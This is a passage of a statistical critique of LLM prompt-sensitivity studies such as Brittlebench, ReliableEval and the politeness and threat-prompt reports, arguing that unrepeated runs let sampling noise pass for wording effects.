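For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the formula gives a flip rate of about 4% if the 50 sampled questions were as easy as the whole test. If flips at that rate went equally in both directions, the standard deviation across templates would be about 0.42 points on 1,172 questions, close to the observed 0.46. Cancelling flips would therefore produce an average about as stable as the one observed, so the stable average does not show that individual answers were stable.

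Hua and colleagues take the rate of identical results as further evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. That is reasonable for ARC-Challenge and SimpleQA, but not for GPQA Diamond, where nearly half the questions had at least one right and one wrong answer. The 52% rate of identical results on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 7 points because it comes from only 50 questions, but the share of unstable answers is large even allowing for that error.

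The study cannot show how many of these flips come from wording, because it had no control that reran identical prompts. If each reply had a 2.6% chance of departing from the model's usual result on that question, all twelve would agree on 73% of questions even if wording had no effect (0.974¹² = 0.73). The chance would have to be 5.3% to produce the agreement seen on GPQA Diamond. Greedy decoding does not rule out such variation in a hosted model like GPT-4.1-mini. In tests by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o's flip rate on college mathematics was at least 9% without any rewording, so run-to-run noise could account for all of the flips on MATH.

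Grading errors may explain some of the flips on NarrativeQA, where the student graders often disagreed. Grading errors and nondeterministic decoding both fit GPQA Diamond less well, because the students agreed closely there and researchers can run Gemma-2 on their own hardware, where greedy decoding can be deterministic. Many of Gemma-2's flips there are therefore probably wording effects, concentrated on hard questions where two options were nearly tied. Running a single template twelve times on the same 50 questions would show whether they are.

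## Best and worst wordings of individual questions

Some studies pick the best and worst wording separately for each question and only then average over the questions. Run-to-run noise has its largest effect here. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p whatever the wording, and researchers run k wordings once each. The worst wording scores a point only if all k answers are right, and the best scores one if any answer is right, so the expected scores are

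worst = pᵏ, best = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly under each of ten wordings, and we sample one independent answer per wording. If we score each question by its worst wording, average accuracy is about 3%. If we score it by its best, average accuracy is almost exactly 100%. Sampling noise alone produces this 97-point gap, since wording has no effect in this example.

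Adding questions to the test does not shrink the expected gap of 97 points between the best and worst wordings. Even 10,000 questions would only measure it more precisely. When researchers compare whole-test scores, lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel before they pick the highest and lowest scores. This cancelling does not happen when they pick the best and worst wording separately for each question. Running each wording 100 times reduces the expected gap to about 14 points.

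### The worst of eleven wordings

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used about 100 user requests from AlpacaEval, a test of how well chat models follow instructions. GPT-4 paraphrased each request ten times, and the researchers checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated the probability that each model's answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own reference answer. This probability is the win rate, and the researchers recorded the highest and lowest win rates across the 11 wordings of each request.

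Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2% over all wordings, but 54.9% with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst. The gap between best and worst ranged from 32 to 54 points across the seven models. The paper does not report decoding settings, repeated runs or error bars.

The size of the wording effect is not settled, because chance alone could produce gaps of this size if the models sampled their answers. Under Wang's U-shaped distribution with a mean of 29.2%, the worst of 11 runs of an unchanged prompt would average 5.9% and the best 61.7%, a gap of 56 points, which is larger than the published one. The comparison is rough because it treats every verdict as a clear win or loss, while the judge could also give probabilities in between. If decoding was fully deterministic, the published gap would come from wording and from any inconsistency in the judge.

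Cao and colleagues also calculated the average gap for smaller numbers of wordings. For Llama-2-70B-chat it was 16.3 points for two wordings, 33.6 for five and 45.5 for all 11. The gap grows almost exactly as the expected range of independent draws from a normal distribution does. That range keeps growing slowly, and at 20 wordings the gap would be about 54 points. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases sufficient because the curve levels off, but the published gap still depends on how many paraphrases the researchers wrote.

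Better evidence of a wording effect comes from comparing models. If some paraphrases are really worse than others, different models should tend to do badly on the same ones, while independent noise would produce no such agreement. Cao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models rank the wordings identically. They describe the agreement within the Llama family as moderate and that among all seven models as much lower. However, W does not average zero when rankings are unrelated. It averages 1 divided by the number of models, so values for groups of different sizes are not comparable. Converting W to the average rank correlation between two models removes this problem:

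| Models compared | Number of models | Reported W | W expected from unrelated rankings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 3 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Gemma family | 2 | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral, 7B versions | 3 | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| All models | 7 | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

The correlations are weak but, over about 100 requests, too consistent to be chance, so some paraphrases seem slightly worse for models in general. The reference answers could also explain the correlations, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new one for each paraphrase, and a poor reference would raise the scores of all seven models.

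Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which wording would do worst. They tested the prompt's familiarity to each model, the model's internal activations, and the model's own preference between two wordings, but none of these worked well. Llama-2-70B-chat preferred the best wording to the worst in 59% of cases, and the other three models tested did so in 50% to 51%. They conclude that the worst prompt is very hard to identify in advance. The same failures would occur if chance largely decided which wording came last, because no feature of a prompt can predict random variation in a single run.

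A related problem exaggerates the benefit of one of their remedies, which averages the next-token probabilities from all 11 wordings to generate a single answer. They reported that this raised the worst performance of Llama-2-70B-chat from 9.4% to 31.4%. These figures aren't comparable, because the first uses the worst of 11 answers to each question, while the second uses the only answer. Compared with the average score across wordings, the method raised performance by 2.2 points on this model and 2.8 on the 7B version, but lowered it by 6.7 on the 13B version.

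### Paraphrase sets with conflicting answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic filters removed those that stayed too close to the original or changed its meaning. This left an average of 8.4 paraphrases per GSM8K problem. Each model answered each wording once.

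Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and always within 7.3. But in up to 47.55% of paraphrase sets, the answers received at least two different labels, such as correct and incorrect. Faghih and colleagues regard these splits as instability that doesn't show up in average accuracy.

A set splits if a single answer differs from the rest, so rare errors can split many sets. If every answer is correct with probability 0.98, a set of twelve runs of an unchanged prompt splits 22% of the time, and a set of nine splits 17% of the time. GPT-4.1 has a split rate of 15% on GSM8K in the main results table. With nine wordings per problem, that rate would result if each answer had a 1.8% chance of differing from the usual result.

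Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding to rule out sampling noise. However, they ran the GPT models through a hosted service, where temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers, and did not repeat the unchanged prompts to check. They ran some open models with vLLM, a program that normally batches requests, so small rounding differences could have affected those answers too.

The published split rates are also inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the appendix reports splits for 25.9% of the problems that the model solved in their original wording and 36.2% of the others. At an accuracy of 94%, that makes 27% overall, not 15%. Another of the paper's measures also supports the higher figure. When two wordings were drawn at random from a set, the model got one right and the other wrong 8% of the time. That probability cannot exceed 50% within a set, so if only 15% of sets were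 split, almost every split set would have to be evenly divided between right and wrong answers. The more common result in each set would then cover 92.5% of answers on average, but the paper reports 94.7%.

The disagreement between two wordings is more useful than the split rate because it does not grow with the number of paraphrases. The next table compares the observed values of both measures on GSM8K with Wang's prediction for sampled runs of an unchanged prompt at the same accuracy. The observed disagreement in the table is about an eighth higher than the published figure because the published figure allows the same paraphrase to be drawn twice. The split rates come from the appendix.

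| Model | Two wordings disagree | Two sampled runs disagree (predicted) | Sets that split | Nine sampled runs split (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 9% | 27% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 10% | 28% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 18% | 51% | 45% |
| Llama-3 8B | 19% | 20% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 26% | 24% | 65% | 61% |

Rewording a GSM8K problem under greedy decoding changed correctness about as often as drawing a second random answer to the same problem would. This suggests that a paraphrase can act like a new random draw, changing which of several nearly tied tokens the model picks without making the problem generally easier or harder. It does not show that the changes were noise, since greedy decoding should produce fewer flips than sampling. The rates do not match on MATH-500, where GPT-4o's results differed between two wordings in 5% of cases and the formula gives 17%.

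Some paraphrases may also have changed the problem. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of GSM8K pairs. If they judged the other 7.6% to differ in meaning, nearly half of all sets of eight paraphrases would contain at least one faulty version. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7% when averaged over paraphrases, but only to 93.6% when scored on the majority answer. Faulty paraphrases would explain this difference, because one bad paraphrase lowers the average but rarely changes the majority answer.

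Faghih and colleagues tested this by adding GPT-5 as a second judge of meaning, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. They then measured how often the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across the paraphrases. This rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama-3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%. They conclude that stricter filtering leaves their findings intact. That is true of the weaker models, but the rate fell by a third to a half for the two stronger ones.

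The paper also treats a correct answer to any paraphrase as evidence of latent knowledge, since a model is unlikely to guess a free-form answer. But this does not show that the new wording brought out the knowledge, because another attempt at the original wording might also have succeeded. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) compared ten attempts at reworded prompts with ten attempts at the unchanged prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The best of three rewording strategies increased the share of problems solved at least once by 6.5% to 13.7% in relative terms, depending on the model. Rewording therefore helped more than repetition alone, although choosing the best strategy after seeing the results inflates the gain.

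Faghih and colleagues also report that many answers that were correct in the original wording became wrong when they took the majority over paraphrases. On SimpleQA, the majority answer was wrong for 41.5% of the questions GPT-3.5 had originally answered correctly. But the model had answered only 9.1% of the original questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky. Under Wang's distribution, repeating the unchanged questions with sampling would overturn about 44% of the correct answers. For GPT-4.1, which was right more often, the figure was 11% with paraphrasing, while sampling would be expected to overturn about 25%. The large loss for GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence of a wording effect, and it is not settled for any of the models how much of the disagreement wording caused.

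### A hundred runs of each question

Repeated runs let researchers compare success rates instead of single answers. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) ran GSM8K problems and their paraphrases 40 times each with GPT-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 0.7, and found that some success rates changed greatly. But at a success rate of 50%, the difference between two sets of 40 runs has a standard error of 11 points. Among a few hundred problems, chance alone could produce a difference of more than 30 points.

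*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, using 100 runs at temperature zero. It compared four prompts: the standard one, the same prompt without its instruction on how to format the answer, one beginning "Please answer the following question" and one beginning "I order you to answer the following question".

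Over 100 runs of the same standard prompt, GPT-4o answered 17.7% of the questions correctly in a majority of runs but not in all of them. For GPT-4o-mini the figure was 10.6%. A study that ran each of 100 paraphrases once could have found similar inconsistency and attributed it to the rewording.

Politeness had no consistent overall effect. A question counted as passed if the model answered it correctly in at least 51 runs. By that measure, GPT-4o scored 4.0 points higher with "I order" than with "Please", but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points higher with "Please" (p = 0.006).

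Removing the formatting instruction had a clearer effect, but only under strict standards. The share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Neither model changed significantly under the majority standard. Answers may have become less consistent, but a small scoring error could also have contributed. If the software failed to read a random 1% of replies, a question that the model always answered correctly would fail the 100-run standard 63% of the time.

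The differences between "Please" and "I order" on single questions were much larger. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest in each direction for GPT-4o. Compared with "I order", "Please" raised accuracy by 22 to 61 points on ten questions and lowered it by 28 to 63 points on ten others. At a success rate of 50%, the difference between two sets of 100 independent runs has a standard error of 7 points. The largest of 198 such differences would reach about 21 points by chance, which is smaller than all 20 of the listed differences.

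The published p-values do not account for selecting the 20 largest gaps from 198 questions. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, 17 of the 20 remain significant at the 5% level. The other three gaps are 22, 22 and 23 points.

This calculation assumes the runs are independent, which is less certain at temperature zero. If the variation comes from batching on the server, requests sent at about the same time may share conditions that affect their answers. A change in those conditions between the "Please" runs and the "I order" runs could then look like an effect of politeness. The report doesn't say whether the researchers alternated the two prompts, and it includes no second set of 100 runs of the same prompt for comparison.

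### Twenty-five runs with threats and tips

A later report from the same group gives much weaker evidence about single questions. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared a baseline prompt with eight that added threats, rewards or emotional appeals, such as "I'll tip you a trillion dollars" or a threat to kick a puppy. These additions change a prompt's content as well as its wording. The group tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and two Gemini Flash models on GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, running each question 25 times per prompt at a temperature of 1.0.

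Most of the overall differences were small. On GPQA, 5 of the 40 comparisons with the baseline were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 2. On MMLU-Pro, 10 were significant. One prompt put the question in an email that threatened to shut the model down. It sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because they replied to the email instead of answering the question. A prompt with a story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same test by close to 10 points.

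The report also describes swings on individual questions, with gains of up to 36 points on GPQA and losses of up to 35 on MMLU-Pro. But with 25 runs, the standard error of a difference is 14 points at a success rate of 50%. If every question had that success rate, the largest difference expected by chance would be about 42 points among the 198 GPQA questions and 39 among the 100 MMLU-Pro questions. Many questions are easier or harder than that, which reduces the noise. If success rates follow a U-shaped distribution centred on 50%, the expected maximum on GPQA is about 36 points, the same as the largest reported gain. These swings are therefore no evidence that the added text changed the answers to particular questions.

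### Gaps that cancel and gaps that recur

The 20 gaps in the study of politeness show how large effects on individual questions can nearly cancel out in an average. The ten gaps in favour of "Please" add up to 315 points and the ten in favour of "I order" add up to 399. Together they shift average accuracy over 198 questions by 0.4 points in favour of "I order". If the direction of each gap had been random, the shift would typically have been about 0.8 points.

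More generally, suppose a change of wording has an independent effect on each of N questions, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. Its effect on the average then has a standard deviation of τ/√N, so effects of 20 points on individual questions would typically move the average over 198 questions by only 1.4 points. Individual effects can be this large when a model is nearly undecided between two options and an irrelevant word shifts it towards one of them. There is no reason to expect "please" to favour the correct option, so it helps on some questions and hurts on others.

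Temperature zero can exaggerate the effects of such near-ties. This may be one reason the gaps reached 63 points in the study at temperature zero but only 36 in the study at temperature 1.0, even though the latter had fewer runs and therefore more noise. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different prompts.

Neither report tested whether its largest gaps recur on fresh runs. They would shrink on average, because choosing the largest gaps also selects favourable noise. The published figures give a rough estimate of the shrinkage. The variance of all 198 gaps is at least 142 squared points, the value it would have if "Please" and "I order" had given identical results on the other 178 questions. Independent run-to-run noise contributes at most 50 squared points, so at least 65% of the variance comes from lasting differences. A fresh set of runs under the same conditions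 should therefore reproduce, on average, at least 65% of a gap's size. For the largest gap, 63 points, that would be about 41 points.

Meincke and colleagues could check this estimate without new runs by selecting the largest gaps from 50 runs per prompt and measuring them again on the other 50. They would need new runs on another day, alternating the two prompts, to rule out a temporary change on the server. If the gaps recurred in those runs, wording would have a large effect on these questions even though it barely changes the overall score.

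## Brittlebench: up to half of the variance assigned to the prompt

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measure prompt sensitivity as a share of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. They attribute part of this variance to differences in question difficulty and the rest to changes in the prompt. The prompt's share is about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They also report that accuracy falls by as much as 12%, and that a single change to the prompt alters the ranking of the open models in 63% of cases. The variance share is the figure most exposed to run-to-run noise, because they ran each version of a prompt only once.

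### The changes and the check on meaning

The study uses eight tests. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The other two, HumanEval and GSM8K, require a program or a worked answer. The models are Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 from OpenAI in its minimal thinking mode, three Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion. The changes to the prompts fall into four groups:

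- Word-level changes are typos, deleted function words such as "of", merged or split words, and extra spaces between words or around punctuation.
- Padding adds quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o rewrite the question with different words, with a different sentence structure, or freely.

Many of these changes damage the text instead of rewording it. Romanou and colleagues treat a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same, so they allow garbled questions as long as a reader can still work out the meaning.

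By that standard the changes were nearly always harmless. A language model checked 2,400 altered questions and found five that had lost information needed to answer them, for example because the phrase "greater than" had been split. Even if all such questions became unanswerable, average accuracy would fall by about 0.2 points. Three human annotators also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

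HumanEval is an exception in practice. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score there from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The prompts contain program code, and the models sometimes copied the damage into their answers, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", and a program with a broken variable name doesn't run. This is a failure to repair corrupted code, which is quite different from sensitivity to wording.

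### Splitting the variance of right and wrong answers

Score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each question, let m be the share of its versions that the model answers correctly. If p is the average accuracy over all questions and versions, the law of total variance gives

p(1 − p) = Var(m) + E[m(1 − m)]

The first term on the right is the item part, which is large when the model nearly always solves some questions and nearly always fails others. The second is the prompt part, which is large when the model solves some versions of a question and fails others. Romanou and colleagues divide the prompt part by the total to get their brittleness score.

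Their statistical model adds an effect for each question to an effect for each version of it, and has no term for residual noise. Any difference between the answers to two versions therefore counts as an effect of the prompt. Now suppose that the model's answer to a given version is itself partly random, and correct with probability q. With many versions of each question, the prompt part becomes

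E[m(1 − m)] = E[variance of q between versions] + E[q(1 − q)]

Only the first term is a wording effect. The second is run-to-run noise, which would remain even if all the versions were identical. Running each version once reveals only the sum of the two. Romanou and colleagues call the prompt part an upper bound, and list among their limitations that they cannot fully separate randomness in the model's output from the effect of their changes.

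The bound is looser for some models than for others. For example, a model might answer half the questions correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, whatever the wording. Its average accuracy is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.21. The noise term is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The brittleness score is therefore 0.17/0.21, or 81%, even though wording doesn't affect the model.

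The U-shaped distribution that Wang found on most tests is more realistic than two groups of questions. The noise term is always half the rate at which two runs disagree, so under this distribution it is p(1 − p)/2, which is half the total variance at any accuracy. A model that samples its answers and ignores wording would therefore have a brittleness score of 50%, or slightly less with a limited number of versions. Most of the open models in Brittlebench also score roughly 50%.

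Running the same prompts more than once would separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. In the 81% example, two versions of a question give one right and one wrong answer 34% of the time, and so do two runs of a single version. The variance caused by wording is half the difference between these two rates, which is zero here. Researchers could rerun just 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, instead of the whole experiment, and measure how often two runs of the same prompt differ in correctness with a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

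Wang's own variance split has the opposite gap, because it includes a component for repeated runs but no separate one for the prompt. A full accounting needs components for questions, prompts and repeated runs, and some studies of creative writing have included all three.

### How each model produced its answers

The match with 50% would be a coincidence if the open models' answers were deterministic. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero. GPT-5 has no temperature setting, so its answers were probably sampled. The paper gives no temperature for the Llama and Qwen models.

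Much of Claude's brittleness score of 25% is probably a real effect of the prompt. Claude averaged about 77% accuracy over the altered prompts, and at that accuracy a score of 25% means that correctness differs between two versions of a prompt on about 9% of questions. If Claude's answers were as stable between identical runs as the one-letter answers that Atil and colleagues measured, run-to-run noise would account for 1 to 9 of the 25 percentage points. If they changed as often as GPT-4o's longer answers to college mathematics questions, noise could account for all 25. The lower range is more likely because Brittlebench's prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, except in one experiment, so Claude's replies were probably short.

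The open models could fall anywhere between the two extremes. The paper says it uses the versions of the six tests in the language model evaluation harness, a standard evaluation program. On multiple-choice tests, this program normally compares the probabilities of the options, which involves no sampling. If the researchers scored the models this way, nearly all of the 50% comes from the prompt. But the October revision also describes software that extracts answers from tags in written replies, which a model can produce with or without sampling. The share is not settled for these models or for GPT-5.

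Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score for each test. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance falls in the prompt part, while on the other four multiple-choice tests most of it comes from the questions. They suggest that MMLU and GPQA are saturated, meaning that many models now know the material about equally well, so differences in robustness dominate. That could be true of MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and guessing could also explain its score. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 0.25 probability of success on every question, so the item part is zero and the brittleness score is 100%. Greedy decoding doesn't rule this out, because the options would be nearly tied.

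The score also depends on which prompt changes the researchers chose. They point out that a more aggressive set would automatically raise the share of variance assigned to the prompt, so the scores can be used to compare models within Brittlebench but are not fixed properties of a model.

### Average drops in accuracy

A high brittleness score is almost no evidence of whether some prompts are worse than others on average. Claude's average accuracy varies across the 14 kinds of altered prompt with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the corresponding variance is less than 0.3% of the total variance in its answers. Almost all of the variance assigned to the prompt comes from questions whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these changes mostly cancel out in the average.

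The average drops are much more reliable because noise averages out over thousands of questions. If the researchers used the full test sets, and Claude's answers to two versions differ in correctness on 9% of the questions, the difference between two of its six-test averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points. For a model whose answers differ in correctness on 20% of the questions, the standard error is 0.6 to 0.7 points.

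For each group of changes, Romanou and colleagues give the largest average drop within the group. The next table shows these figures for seven of the eight models, in percentage points, with 95% intervals from the paper's appendix. The open models' prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 (4.22 to 10.12) | 1.87 (0.15 to 4.77) | 0.38 (0.00 to 1.49) |
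| GPT-5 | 9.32 (4.08 to 17.22) | 0.77 (0.00 to 10.91) | 5.66 (0.69 to 12.35) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 (3.19 to 15.60) | 5.41 (4.28 to 7.11) | 0.49 (0.17 to 1.18) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 (3.47 to 17.54) | 16.47 (10.42 to 24.38) | 0.60 (0.06 to 1.27) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 (5.40 to 15.18) | 6.65 (2.55 to 13.09) | 0.88 (0.18 to 1.95) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 (4.16 to 15.47) | 10.51 (5.61 to 16.41) | −0.01 (0.00 to 0.98) |
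| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 (5.01 to 17.17) | 21.61 (15.08 to 28.48) | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.06) |

If none of the three kinds of paraphrase affected Claude, the largest of their drops would still average about 0.3 points by chance. The measured drops were 0.08, 0.38 and −0.07 points (a negative drop is a gain), and the published figure is the largest, 0.38. Paraphrasing therefore had no detectable effect on Claude's average accuracy. For the six kinds of word-level change, chance would contribute only about 0.4 points of Claude's 6.49-point drop.

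The paraphrasing figures also have a floor at or near zero. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, but the table shows a drop of 0.00. An interval that excludes zero, such as the one for Qwen3-32B (0.17 to 1.18), is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest of three noisy drops will usually be positive even if paraphrasing does nothing.

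To calculate the intervals, Romanou and colleagues repeatedly drew six tests at random from the original six, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the largest drop each time. They did not resample the questions within a test or run any prompt again. Each test's drop already contains some noise from the choice of questions and from variation between runs, so the intervals reflect part of that noise. But they mainly show how much the tests differ from one another, and six tests are too few to estimate that well. This is why the interval for GPT-5's word-level drop is 13 points wide, although question noise contributes less than a point to the drop's standard error.

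The drops from word-level damage are many times larger than the noise and occur in all eight models (Qwen3-4B's figure is 9.27). Typos lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Deleting function words lowered them by 4.6 and 8.3 points, and adding runs of spaces between words by 6.5 and 4.5. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy also fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose, which noise would not produce. Padding the prompt with more spaces or line breaks made little consistent difference, while adding more quotation marks lowered accuracy sharply.

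### GPT-5's losses

GPT-5's paraphrasing result is harder to interpret. Its score dropped by 4.8, 5.7 and 4.6 points under the three kinds of paraphrase, so the high figure in the table does not come from selecting one unlucky result. Ordinary sampling noise also cannot explain an average loss of 5 points over the six tests.

GPT-5's results across the 14 kinds of change are odd, however. Its accuracy fell by at least 3.5 points with each of the eleven kinds other than padding, but stayed within a point of the baseline with padding. Even extra spaces around punctuation lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 for Claude. GPT-5 may be sensitive to nearly every change except padding. But the same pattern would appear if the researchers had tested the baseline and padded prompts under one set of conditions and everything else under another, for example with a different version of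 the model or the scoring software. Running the unaltered questions again alongside the paraphrases would distinguish the two explanations. Without that control, how much paraphrasing affects GPT-5 remains uncertain.

The minimal thinking mode also limits the result. Romanou and colleagues chose it to reduce computing costs and regard their results as a lower bound on GPT-5's performance. They did not test whether the losses shrink when the model reasons at its usual length.

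Brittlebench tested step-by-step reasoning with Claude, using typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Reasoning reduced the average drop in score only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Even without reasoning, the drop was much smaller than in the main results, where the same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. The main results give each test equal weight, while the reasoning experiment pools all the questions, most of which come from MMLU, and excludes any question for which the software could not extract an answer. Some of Claude's loss in the main results may therefore be scoring error, though the difference in weighting could also explain the gap.

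### Padding and the scoring of open models

Scoring is a more serious problem for the open models. The tables of their results exist in two versions, which cover the same six tests but disagree widely:

| Model and change (no worked examples) | Baseline, one version | Drop | Baseline, other version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, line breaks | 47.6% | 11.9 points | 75.7% | −0.4 points |
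| Qwen3-32B, line breaks | 54.8% | 10.7 points | 81.5% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation marks | 48.7% | 2.9 points | 78.5% | 16.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quotation marks | 46.9% | 2.6 points | 43.5% | 21.6 points |

The intervals in the appendix are for the version on the right. The abstract's figure of 12% seems to come from the version on the left, where line breaks lower Qwen3-4B's score by 11.9 points. In the version on the right, the same change raises the score slightly.

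Differences of this size between two tests of the same model cannot be sampling noise. The most likely cause is a change in how the researchers obtained or scored the answers, since that would also explain why the Qwen baselines rose by almost 30 points. Padding may also cause scoring errors of the kind that Hua and colleagues found. Padding does change the recorded scores, but it is not settled how much of that change reflects the models' ability to answer the questions.

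The results on GSM8K raise the same suspicion. Llama 3.3 70B solved 53.8% of the original problems, and adding a persona or an emotional appeal raised this to 65.6%. Phi-3.5-mini, a far smaller model, averaged 82.1% on GSM-Symbolic's variations on such problems. Padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. The low baselines suggest that the software failed to read many correct solutions. If so, an added sentence could raise the score by changing how the model presents its answer.

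Paraphrasing results changed less between the two versions. Without worked examples, the largest drop in any open model was about 1.1 points in one version and 1.2 in the other. In the older-looking results, paraphrasing mostly raised scores slightly, perhaps because GPT-4o's rewrites were clearer than the original questions. In either version, an ordinary paraphrase lowers these models' scores only slightly on average, if at all.

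### How many rewordings a reliable score needs

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) assume that models are sensitive to wording and ask how many rewordings a researcher should average over. They call an evaluation reliable if, with at least 90% probability, the mean and the variance of its scores are both within 0.01 of the values for all possible rewordings.

Nobody can list all possible rewordings, so Brittlebench approximates them with 100 random ones. For multiple-choice tests, each of these combines a paraphrased instruction with a new order, numbering style and separator for the options. A reference model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers the whole test under all 100. The researchers then draw smaller sets from the 100 and find the smallest size at which the results nearly always stay within 0.01 of those for the full set. This size varied between tests and models. The size found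 with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was a usable upper limit for the larger one, which would reduce the computation needed for the estimate.

The method runs each rewording only once, so the variance of the scores includes run-to-run noise from decoding as well as the effect of wording. The amount of noise differs between models because they ran at different temperatures. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran at zero, Grok-3 at 0.1, DeepSeek-V3 at 0.3 and GPT-4o at 1.0. Sampling alone would give GPT-4o's scores on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond a standard deviation of 2.5 points at 50% accuracy, according to Wang's formula. The procedure would then recommend about 20 rewordings even if wording had no effect. On MMLU, where Lior and colleagues used the same 5,700 questions every time, this noise would be less than 0.4 points at 80% accuracy, so any larger variation must come mainly from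 the prompts.

SimpleQA scores also include noise from the choice of questions, because each rewording was tested on a new sample of 1,000 questions from about 4,000. At an accuracy of 40%, the change of questions alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

None of this matters much for the method's practical purpose, because getting a stable average score requires averaging out every source of noise. It does matter for the claim that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show substantial prompt sensitivity, because part of the spread behind that claim, especially GPT-4o's, would appear without any rewording. Lior and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond but left the effect of decoding to future work. Running each of the 100 rewordings twice on the same questions would be enough to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. Noise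 that is independent between runs does not contribute to the covariance between the first and second scores, so that covariance would estimate the variance that comes from wording.

Neither study includes any Google Gemini model, or newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Brittlebench's largest losses from paraphrasing come from GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so they are a poor guide to how the omitted models respond to a reworded question.

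## Experiments that compare rewording with repetition

Several studies from 2026 included a repeat control, which Brittlebench and ReliableEval lacked. Most of these studies test models on judging or recommending rather than on answering exam questions.

### Judges that see every item four times

*JudgeSense* has 880 items in four tasks. The judge model decides whether a statement is true (factuality), rates a summary from 1 to 5 (coherence), picks the passage that better answers a query (relevance) or picks the better of two responses (preference). Each item comes with two differently worded instructions for the same verdict. For example, the model judges whether a statement is "factually correct" under one instruction and whether the same statement is "accurate" under the other.

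Each judge receives both instructions twice. The measure is the share of items that get the same verdict under both instructions, minus the share that get the same verdict when an instruction is repeated. A negative result means that rewording reduces agreement, and the drop is given below in percentage points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same factuality verdict on all 250 statements when the same instruction was repeated. Rewording the instruction changed 11 verdicts, which lowered agreement to 95.6%, a drop of 4.4 points (95% interval 2.0 to 7.2). Across the 24 judges with usable factuality results, agreement averaged 96.8% on repetition and 91.1% after rewording.

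### Noise that imitates a wording effect, and noise that hides one

One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its coherence rating on 37% of summaries when the instruction was reworded, and also on 37% when the same instruction was repeated. The two rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Without the repeat control, the model would have looked extremely sensitive to wording.

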